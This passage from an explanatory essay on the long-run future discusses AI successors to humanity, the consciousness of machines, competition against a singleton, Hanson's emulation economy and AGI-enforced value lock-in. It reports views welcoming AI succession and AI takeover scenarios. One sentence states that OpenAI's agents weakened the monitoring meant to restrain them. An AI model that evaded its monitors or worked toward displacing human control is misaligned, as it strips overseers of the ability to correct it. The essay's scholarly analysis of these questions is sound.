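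|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (as bad as humans would be good) | 1.75 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.125 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

The results depend heavily on how easily intelligence evolves. If another species and aliens each had only a 1 percent chance of taking humanity's place, nothing would replace humanity in about 98 percent of cases, and extinction would eliminate nearly all of the future's expected value. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) also notes that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would threaten the planet's long-term habitability, which makes a successor species less likely.

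A replacement might also arrive late. If a new species took 200 million years to appear and never left Earth, it would miss a fifth of a habitable period of a billion years. If it spread to other stars and lasted until they burned out, it would miss about 0.0002 percent of the time available. Baum and colleagues point out that a delay doesn't reduce a civilization's final size if it grows to a fixed limit and stays there, but does if its growth must stop at a fixed date. Cosmic expansion may impose such a date by carrying distant galaxies out of reach.

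AI differs from the other replacements because it could cause human extinction and then take humanity's place. MacAskill thinks an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a growing civilization, and plausibly keep aliens out. To call this bad for the long-run future, one has to judge that the AI's civilization would be worse than a human one, not just that some civilization is better than none.

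This creates a problem for anyone who thinks that only extinction has predictable effects on the distant future. MacAskill and Assadi observe that such a person should try to maximise the chance that "human-originating civilization" survives. AI safety work wouldn't serve that aim, because a civilization of machines that had killed everyone would still have originated with humans. MacAskill adds that if people can judge an AI civilization to be worse than a human one, they can presumably also judge between human futures, such as one dominated by the United States and one dominated by China.

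MacAskill suspects that most readers will expect a civilization run by AI to be worse, and elsewhere in *Better Futures* he groups a takeover by misaligned AI with extinction as a future of roughly zero value. That judgement is about what such an AI would do with its power. Losing human control wouldn't by itself make the future worthless, and in another essay in the series MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse allow that AI systems might run a nearly ideal society if they found the right moral view and acted on it.

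### The case for accepting successors

Some people would welcome machines that took humanity's place. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec expected such machines to outgrow people as children outgrow their parents. He regarded them as humanity's heirs even though they would carry none of its genes.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, considers succession inevitable. Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, records the argument in four steps:

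1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things gain resources and power.

Patel accepts all four steps, but "inevitable" is too strong. Countries can agree on a single restriction without a unified view of the world, as nearly all did when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The fourth step doesn't account for cases like the atomic bomb, which the army had even though the knowledge belonged to Szilard and his colleagues. Even if each step had a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have only a 66 percent chance. Sutton also counts technologically augmented humans as possible successors, so his conclusion could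 be true without any machine taking over.

Sutton welcomes succession for reasons separate from the claim that it will happen. He describes the history of the universe as a sequence in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Animals and plants are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. He thinks AI systems will understand intelligence well enough to design their successors, and that people should take pride in having started this transition.

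By Sutton's test, today's neural networks resemble replicators more than designed beings, because engineers can copy them perfectly but don't understand most of what happens inside them. A new stage in the universe's history could also be bad, and the arrival of predators is a possible example.

Sutton thinks people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or as strangers and feel horror. Patel replies that kinship isn't enough, because the Nazis were human and nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Patel prefers to compare AI developers with parents who don't plan their children's careers but try to raise them to be honest and to refuse harmful requests.

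Sutton doubts that there are universal values to teach, and thinks it is aggressive to insist that the future go the way one wants. But he agrees that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. That condition is hard to meet if succession will happen whatever people want, because those who object to it won't have chosen it.

According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also argued that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical, and warned that they might eventually assert themselves as our successors. If the systems have interests of their own, this is a serious moral argument against mistreating them, and perhaps against building them for servitude. But people can respect those interests without letting the systems govern.

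Daniel Faggella, who founded the research firm Emerj, uses the term "worthy successor" for an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people should gladly let it determine the future of life. In his view, it would have to be conscious and able to keep expanding its own powers. He doesn't think developers should race to build whatever they can, because a machine could be powerful enough to replace humanity without being a worthy successor.

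Such enthusiasts often find researchers who study existential risk too gloomy. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies argues that Bostrom treats superintelligence as a threat and not as an opportunity. The complaint has some merit, since a very good successor could be worth more than anything people would achieve alone. But people can wait for a good successor rather than risk a bad one that they may be unable to undo.

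### Giving weight to humans as such

Max Tegmark recounts in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Google co-founder Larry Page argued with Elon Musk about digital life at a party and called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans. The accusation likens preferring one's own species to preferring one's own race. On this view, if a machine can think, feel and care about others as well as a person can, being made of silicon shouldn't count against it.

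The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a preference for humans in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude, perhaps correctly, that the world would be better without people. He thought it would be reasonable to resist them anyway, and he would ask anyone who supported the aliens which side they were on. On this view, people can favor humans without believing that humans are the most valuable beings in the universe, just as parents can favor their children without believing that they are the best in the school.

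This kind of loyalty has limits. Parents may feed their own children first but may not steal food from starving neighbours. Similarly, loyalty to humans could justify refusing to give way to machines, but not cruelty to them. Loyalty also gives little guidance about slow change, because people who modified themselves over many generations might never reach a point where it ended.

How the replacement happens also matters. People might die out peacefully after choosing to have no children, or an AI might kill them all. If only total welfare counted, the two outcomes could have nearly the same value, because the machines' welfare would soon far exceed what the killing destroyed. Suppose the killing shortened eight billion lives by an average of 40 years, a loss of 320 billion years of life. A trillion machines, each as well off as a person, would live that many years in about four months.

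Most people think murder is wrong even if it leads to happiness later. MacAskill's argument for improving the long-run future is compatible with this view, because he says that good consequences don't justify every means of achieving them. A machine civilization could therefore be valuable even if it came about through an unforgivable crime.

Some theories also deny that happy machines would make up for lost human lives. Greaves notes that the badness of extinction is less clear on "person-affecting" views, which hold roughly that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. On such a view, the people an AI killed would suffer a terrible loss, but merely possible people and machines would lose nothing by never existing. The quality of the successors would then have little bearing on whether the takeover was bad.

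### Whether the successors would be conscious

Greaves takes the impartial side of the dispute, arguing that replacement by AI or another species needn't be a catastrophe if the successors have what Greaves thinks makes humans special, namely intelligence and sentience, the capacity to feel. A machine with volition might lack sentience. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a society full of technological marvels in which nobody is conscious, and compared it to "a Disneyland without children".

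A future with unconscious machines could still have value. Greaves points out that they might create large numbers of other beings with good lives. Such machines would matter for what they did for others, as hospital equipment does. Conscious machines wouldn't necessarily be better, because they could suffer.

Nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious. Language models learn from what people write about their feelings, so a model could describe grief convincingly whether or not it felt any. A machine with a different design might feel a great deal and have no way to express it.

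Someone unsure whether machine successors would be conscious can still calculate how good their civilization would have to be for replacing a human one to be worthwhile on average. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the machines would be conscious, and that their civilization would be worthless if they weren't. A conscious machine civilization would then have to be more than 3.3 times as good as a human one (1/0.3 ≈ 3.3). If that 30 percent were split into a 10 percent chance that the machines would suffer as much as humans would have flourished and a 20 percent chance that they would be happy, the happy civilization would have to be more than 5.5 times as good (0.2 × 5.5 − 0.1 = 1).

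Those who expect machines to be vastly happier or more numerous than people may think this easy to achieve. But the calculation assumes that people must choose now. If they kept control for another century, they might learn what consciousness is and could still hand over power afterwards. Handing it over sooner might leave nobody able to care if the machines turned out to feel nothing.

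## Whether competition or deliberate control would shape the long run

To keep control for another century before deciding about successors, people would have to make everyone wait. If one company or country goes ahead, the others may have to follow or fall behind, even if they would rather wait. Writers on the long-run future therefore tend to expect either that competition will keep selecting whatever spreads best, or that some agent or agreement will become strong enough to decide what may spread. This resembles the difference between feral and domesticated AI, but it also applies to people, companies and states.

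### Fitness without anything people value

Nick Bostrom describes the danger of unchecked competition in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Evolution led from microbes to people, but Bostrom argues that it might not continue to produce better forms of life. Humans evolved a taste for music, jokes and play when these gave them an evolutionary advantage, perhaps because good dancers and storytellers were showing off abilities that are hard to fake. Digital minds could prove their abilities using fewer resources, for instance by letting an auditor inspect them. Minds that spent no resources on play would then have more left for copying themselves.

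In Bostrom's most extreme case, digital minds buy their abilities from suppliers. A mind might replace its own arithmetic with a better module, then do the same with its memory and planning. If modules could do the work of consciousness at a lower cost, minds that kept it would become less competitive. The result could be the unconscious society that Bostrom later described in *Superintelligence*.

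Even a very small disadvantage would be enough to leave a group with almost nothing in the long run. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, and one falls behind the other by 0.05 percent a year because it spends a little on art and play. After about 9,200 years, that group has only 1 percent of the total. Restraint by individuals doesn't help, since those who practise it fall behind.

Bostrom concludes that under these conditions only a singleton could prevent the outcome. A singleton is a single decision-making body at the highest level in the world, able to prevent threats to its supremacy. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. A singleton could prevent the outcome without abolishing competition, by changing which traits are advantageous. In the example, a tax of 0.05 percent a year on the faster group would let the other keep up.

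### Hanson's economy of copied minds

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson worked out what unchecked competition might look like if engineers learned to emulate human brains before they could design an equally capable AI. He expanded the idea into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), where he calls the emulations "ems".

A copied adult needs no childhood or schooling, so the population of emulations could grow as fast as factories could build computers for them. Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer deciding whether to allow herself to be copied. She agrees if the copy would earn enough to find its life worth living, even if it had to borrow the price of its hardware. She keeps agreeing until wages fall to the lowest level she would accept. A few such lawyers would be enough to lower wages for all the others, and a large share of contract lawyers would then be copies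 of one person.

In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson gave an emulation's wage as the sum of three costs: renting and running the hardware, training for the job divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the work. If hardware costs $3,000 a year, the extra is $500, and $300,000 of training is spread over 10,000 copies, training adds only $30 per copy. A year's work then costs $3,530, which is less than an ordinary person could live on in a rich country.

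Low wages would also select for capable emulations who valued life even when it was hard. Hanson doesn't expect them to become as poor as possible, because those who made copies just for pleasure would run out of money. He expects selection to favour lineages that earn the highest long-term return on their investments, including new copies. Lenders would speed this up by seeking the borrowers most likely to repay. Hanson calculates that an emulation with a body seven millimetres tall could run about 260 times as fast as a person, so it would live through about 2,600 years in a calendar decade. Selection among emulations would therefore not be limited by slow human generations, as it is in Rainey's inherited partnerships of people and AI.

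Ordinary people could still benefit, since total wealth would rise. Anyone who owned shares in the firms that lent to emulations could stop working and keep getting richer. Hanson expects their descendants to be "a rich but marginalized lineage". People who owned nothing but their ability to work would need support from taxes on the emulations. A country could ban copying instead, but without a world government or strong international agreements, the emulations would develop elsewhere.

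Hanson doubts that emulations would seize everything by force. He compares them to short people, who could kill all the tall people tonight but don't, because they have tall friends and know that some other group might be next. He therefore recommends integrating emulations into society rather than segregating them. His argument depends on loyalties that cut across groups. These might be weaker if billions of workers were copies of a few dozen people, as he thinks possible, because the division between them and everyone else would be unusually clear.

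Bryan Caplan, another economist, argued in Econlib (2016) that Hanson relies too much on how typical humans behave. If employers copied only a tiny selection of people, they would mostly choose humble workaholics who were content to serve. The emulations would then have little desire to rule, and their owners would hold the power. But an owner who preferred docile workers would still have to compete with lineages that worked for themselves.

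The prediction about wages doesn't depend on emulations. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce what a person does, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Such wages could still be comfortable if the computing power were expensive. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives a more pessimistic long-run outlook, because investment can't create more land or energy.

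Wages might also rise before they fell. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* shows how machines that do only a few jobs make the remaining human work more valuable, while machines that can do most jobs replace it. We could therefore infer little about what comes later from rising wages in the early years of AI.

### Futures that nobody chose

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Competition set up deliberately, such as elections or a regulated market, doesn't count. The definition is neutral about value, so an evolutionary future could turn out well.

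The main historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so their societies were larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Nobody could have stopped this, because Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across continents.

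Competition seems to have less influence today. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks this puts them at a disadvantage. Assadi suggests that competition is weak at present because most people live far above subsistence and technology changes too fast for any one set of practices to take over. Both conditions could end. If technology eventually stopped improving, there would be enough time for the most competitive practices to take over.

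Assadi considers three ways to prevent an evolutionary future.

A world government could ban practices that succeed in competition but that nobody wants. It might form by agreement or by conquest, and uneven economic growth could make conquest possible. During the industrial revolution, Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 percent to about 15 percent, which means its output grew about 17.5-fold relative to the rest of the world's. The same relative growth would take a country from 15 percent to about 76 percent. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take it to, say, 95 percent, but that would require more relative growth than Britain had. Wealth may not be enough for conquest. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery could inflict very heavy losses on an attacker.

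**Strong coordination** could work without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, policing the system themselves. States find this harder because they can't guarantee that they will keep an agreement later. A country that accepts 60 percent of a disputed territory may use its new strength to demand the rest. Large deposits that a country loses if it breaks a treaty would help. Robots that both sides build to enforce the treaty might also help, but each side would have to trust the shared software. In a 2015 contest to write deceptive code for checking nuclear warheads, the winning program looked honest but would have let a country get credit for dismantling fake warheads.

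**Strong defensive advantage** would let a group ignore its competitors, which makes it the clearest exception to Bostrom's conclusion. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands, the hunter-gatherers there had nothing to fear from farmers. Distance might protect space settlements in the same way. A group that cared about art could compete as hard as everyone else until it was safe, and enjoy its art afterwards. It would need great patience, and it would have to keep its values while it waited.

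If an evolutionary future is certain without any of these, it is at least as likely as all three failing. Someone who gives each a 30 percent chance of succeeding if the others have failed should therefore put the probability of an evolutionary future at 34 percent or more (0.7³). Assadi concludes that dismissing the possibility requires great confidence that at least one will succeed. That confidence can come from several moderate judgements, since a 78 percent chance of success at each step lowers the minimum to about 1 percent. However, whatever prevented a world government, such as deep distrust between countries, would probably prevent strong agreements too. These figures also leave out futures in which humanity dies out or an AI seizes power first.

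### How control could last

Past rulers lost control because they died, their successors disagreed with them, or rivals overthrew them. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all human work, would remove these limits. Computers can store a detailed set of goals without losing information, and AI systems that don't age could keep enforcing them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think institutions built this way could pursue almost any goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

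They call the start of such a period lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes how a dominant power could lock in a constitution. It would train an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution, give the AGI authority over the police and the army, and store copies of it in many places. As later versions learned and changed, officials could reload the original to check whether the newer ones still followed the founders' intentions. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify the goals of the other's machines.

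MacAskill adds several other mechanisms:

- **Long life.** If Stalin could have copied his mind, every member of the Politburo and the army might have been Stalin, indefinitely.
- **Designed successors.** Rulers who chose the preferences of the next generation would hardly need surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel.
- **Self-modification.** A zealot could make a belief unshakeable, even by new evidence.
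- **Technological maturity.** Once there was nothing important left to invent, no invention could upset the existing order.
- **Settlement of space.** If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first could keep them.

A regime wouldn't need all this at the start. It might secure ten years in power, use them to secure 20 more, and then 40, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Success depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 10 percent per period, the regime has only a 17 percent chance of surviving the 17 periods needed to pass a million years. If the risk halves each period, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, the chance of lasting forever is about 81 percent.

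MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the future's possible value by about a third, mostly through causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that MacAskill's earlier book on the subject uses one name for different things. A ruler could fix the world's values by force, but competition in a stable world could also settle on whichever values spread best, so values that stop changing were not necessarily chosen by anyone.

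### Why control might fail

One objection is that goals drift. Random copying errors are the easiest kind of drift to prevent. Suppose nine copies of an AI's goals each have a 1 percent chance of corruption in a year, and every year engineers restore all nine to the majority version. A corrupted version could become the majority only if at least five copies were corrupted in the same year. Even if all the corrupted copies were identical, the chance of this would be about 1 in 82 million a year, or roughly 1 percent over a million years.

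The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If a flaw in their common design had a one-in-a-million chance each year of affecting every copy, the goals would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years. The goals would also need interpreting. The original AI might not understand the disputes of a civilization a million years later, and a version that had learned enough to understand them might no longer share the original's judgement.

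A reader of Forethought's *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* objected that self-modification works like faster evolution, so those who lock in their values will lose to those who keep the ability to change. The objection is serious wherever rivals remain, but a singleton could stop rivals from appearing.

A singleton could still break up from within. The officials or machines that check everyone else's loyalty could conspire, and OpenAI's agents have already weakened the monitoring meant to restrain them. In Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson observes that many kinds of system decay with time, and warns that global governance could make the whole world's system decay together. A world government that lasted a million years would have ruled for only 0.1% of the billion years that Earth may remain habitable.

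Outside rivals are a more distant threat. Finnveden pointed out to Assadi that the same problems return whenever civilizations from different planets meet. If Hanson and colleagues are right that we could meet an expanding civilization in 200 million to two billion years, a singleton might face no outside rivals for a very long time, but not for trillions of years.

The goals could also be wrong from the start. Efforts to shape the character of today's models often change their behaviour only in narrow contexts, so nobody yet knows how to give an AI the goal of enforcing a whole constitution. This is a reason to doubt that rulers would get the future they intended, but a much weaker reason to doubt lock-in, because an AI could protect the wrong goals just as well. A constitution that allowed amendments would let people correct mistakes, but would also make drift possible.

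### Where humanity would stand

Either outcome could include entities more powerful than humanity. A singleton could prevail over everyone else almost by definition. A singleton whose decisions were enforced by human police and soldiers would depend on people, as today's states do, but an AGI that enforced a constitution with robots would not. The AGI would keep its goals without being told to and could overrule every living person, even if people had written those goals long before. By the definitions used here, it would be a non-human power with a will of its own.

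Competition need not produce a single agent more powerful than humanity. Many lineages of machines could together own nearly everything even if no single lineage could defeat humanity. People would then have lost control of the future to a process that has no goals. A lineage or an alliance of lineages might still grow strong enough to defeat humanity, and competition would give it reasons to try if humans held resources it could use.

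| Outcome | Who would hold power | What people could still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked competition | Whichever lineages grow fastest | Who owns capital at the start, and taxes and treaties while they last |
| A singleton that people design | The AI or officials who enforce its rules | The rules, and whether anyone can change them |
| An AI that takes control for its own ends | The AI | Almost nothing afterwards, so mainly how they train it |
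| Lasting defensive advantage | Everyone who holds defensible territory | How they divide territory, such as star systems, at the outset |

Under competition, people could go on acting for a long time, but rivals would gradually undo the effects of any action that put people at a disadvantage. Under lasting control, what people did before it was established could matter for millions of years, while what they did afterwards might hardly matter. Assadi points out that the more reason there is to think that competition overrides human decisions, the less reason there is to expect a decision to prevent it.

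Trying to prevent competition from shaping the long run could also make things worse. Assadi cites Caplan's warning that a worldwide totalitarian state might be unusually stable, because its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with and it could stagnate without falling behind other states. Assadi thinks agreements between countries may be a more promising aim than world government.

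MacAskill proposes keeping options open by preventing autocracy, slowing any intelligence explosion and making commitments explicitly temporary. An expiry date would be most useful for rules about space, where the first claims could otherwise last indefinitely. But an expiry date works only if the people in power can't make themselves impossible to remove before it arrives.
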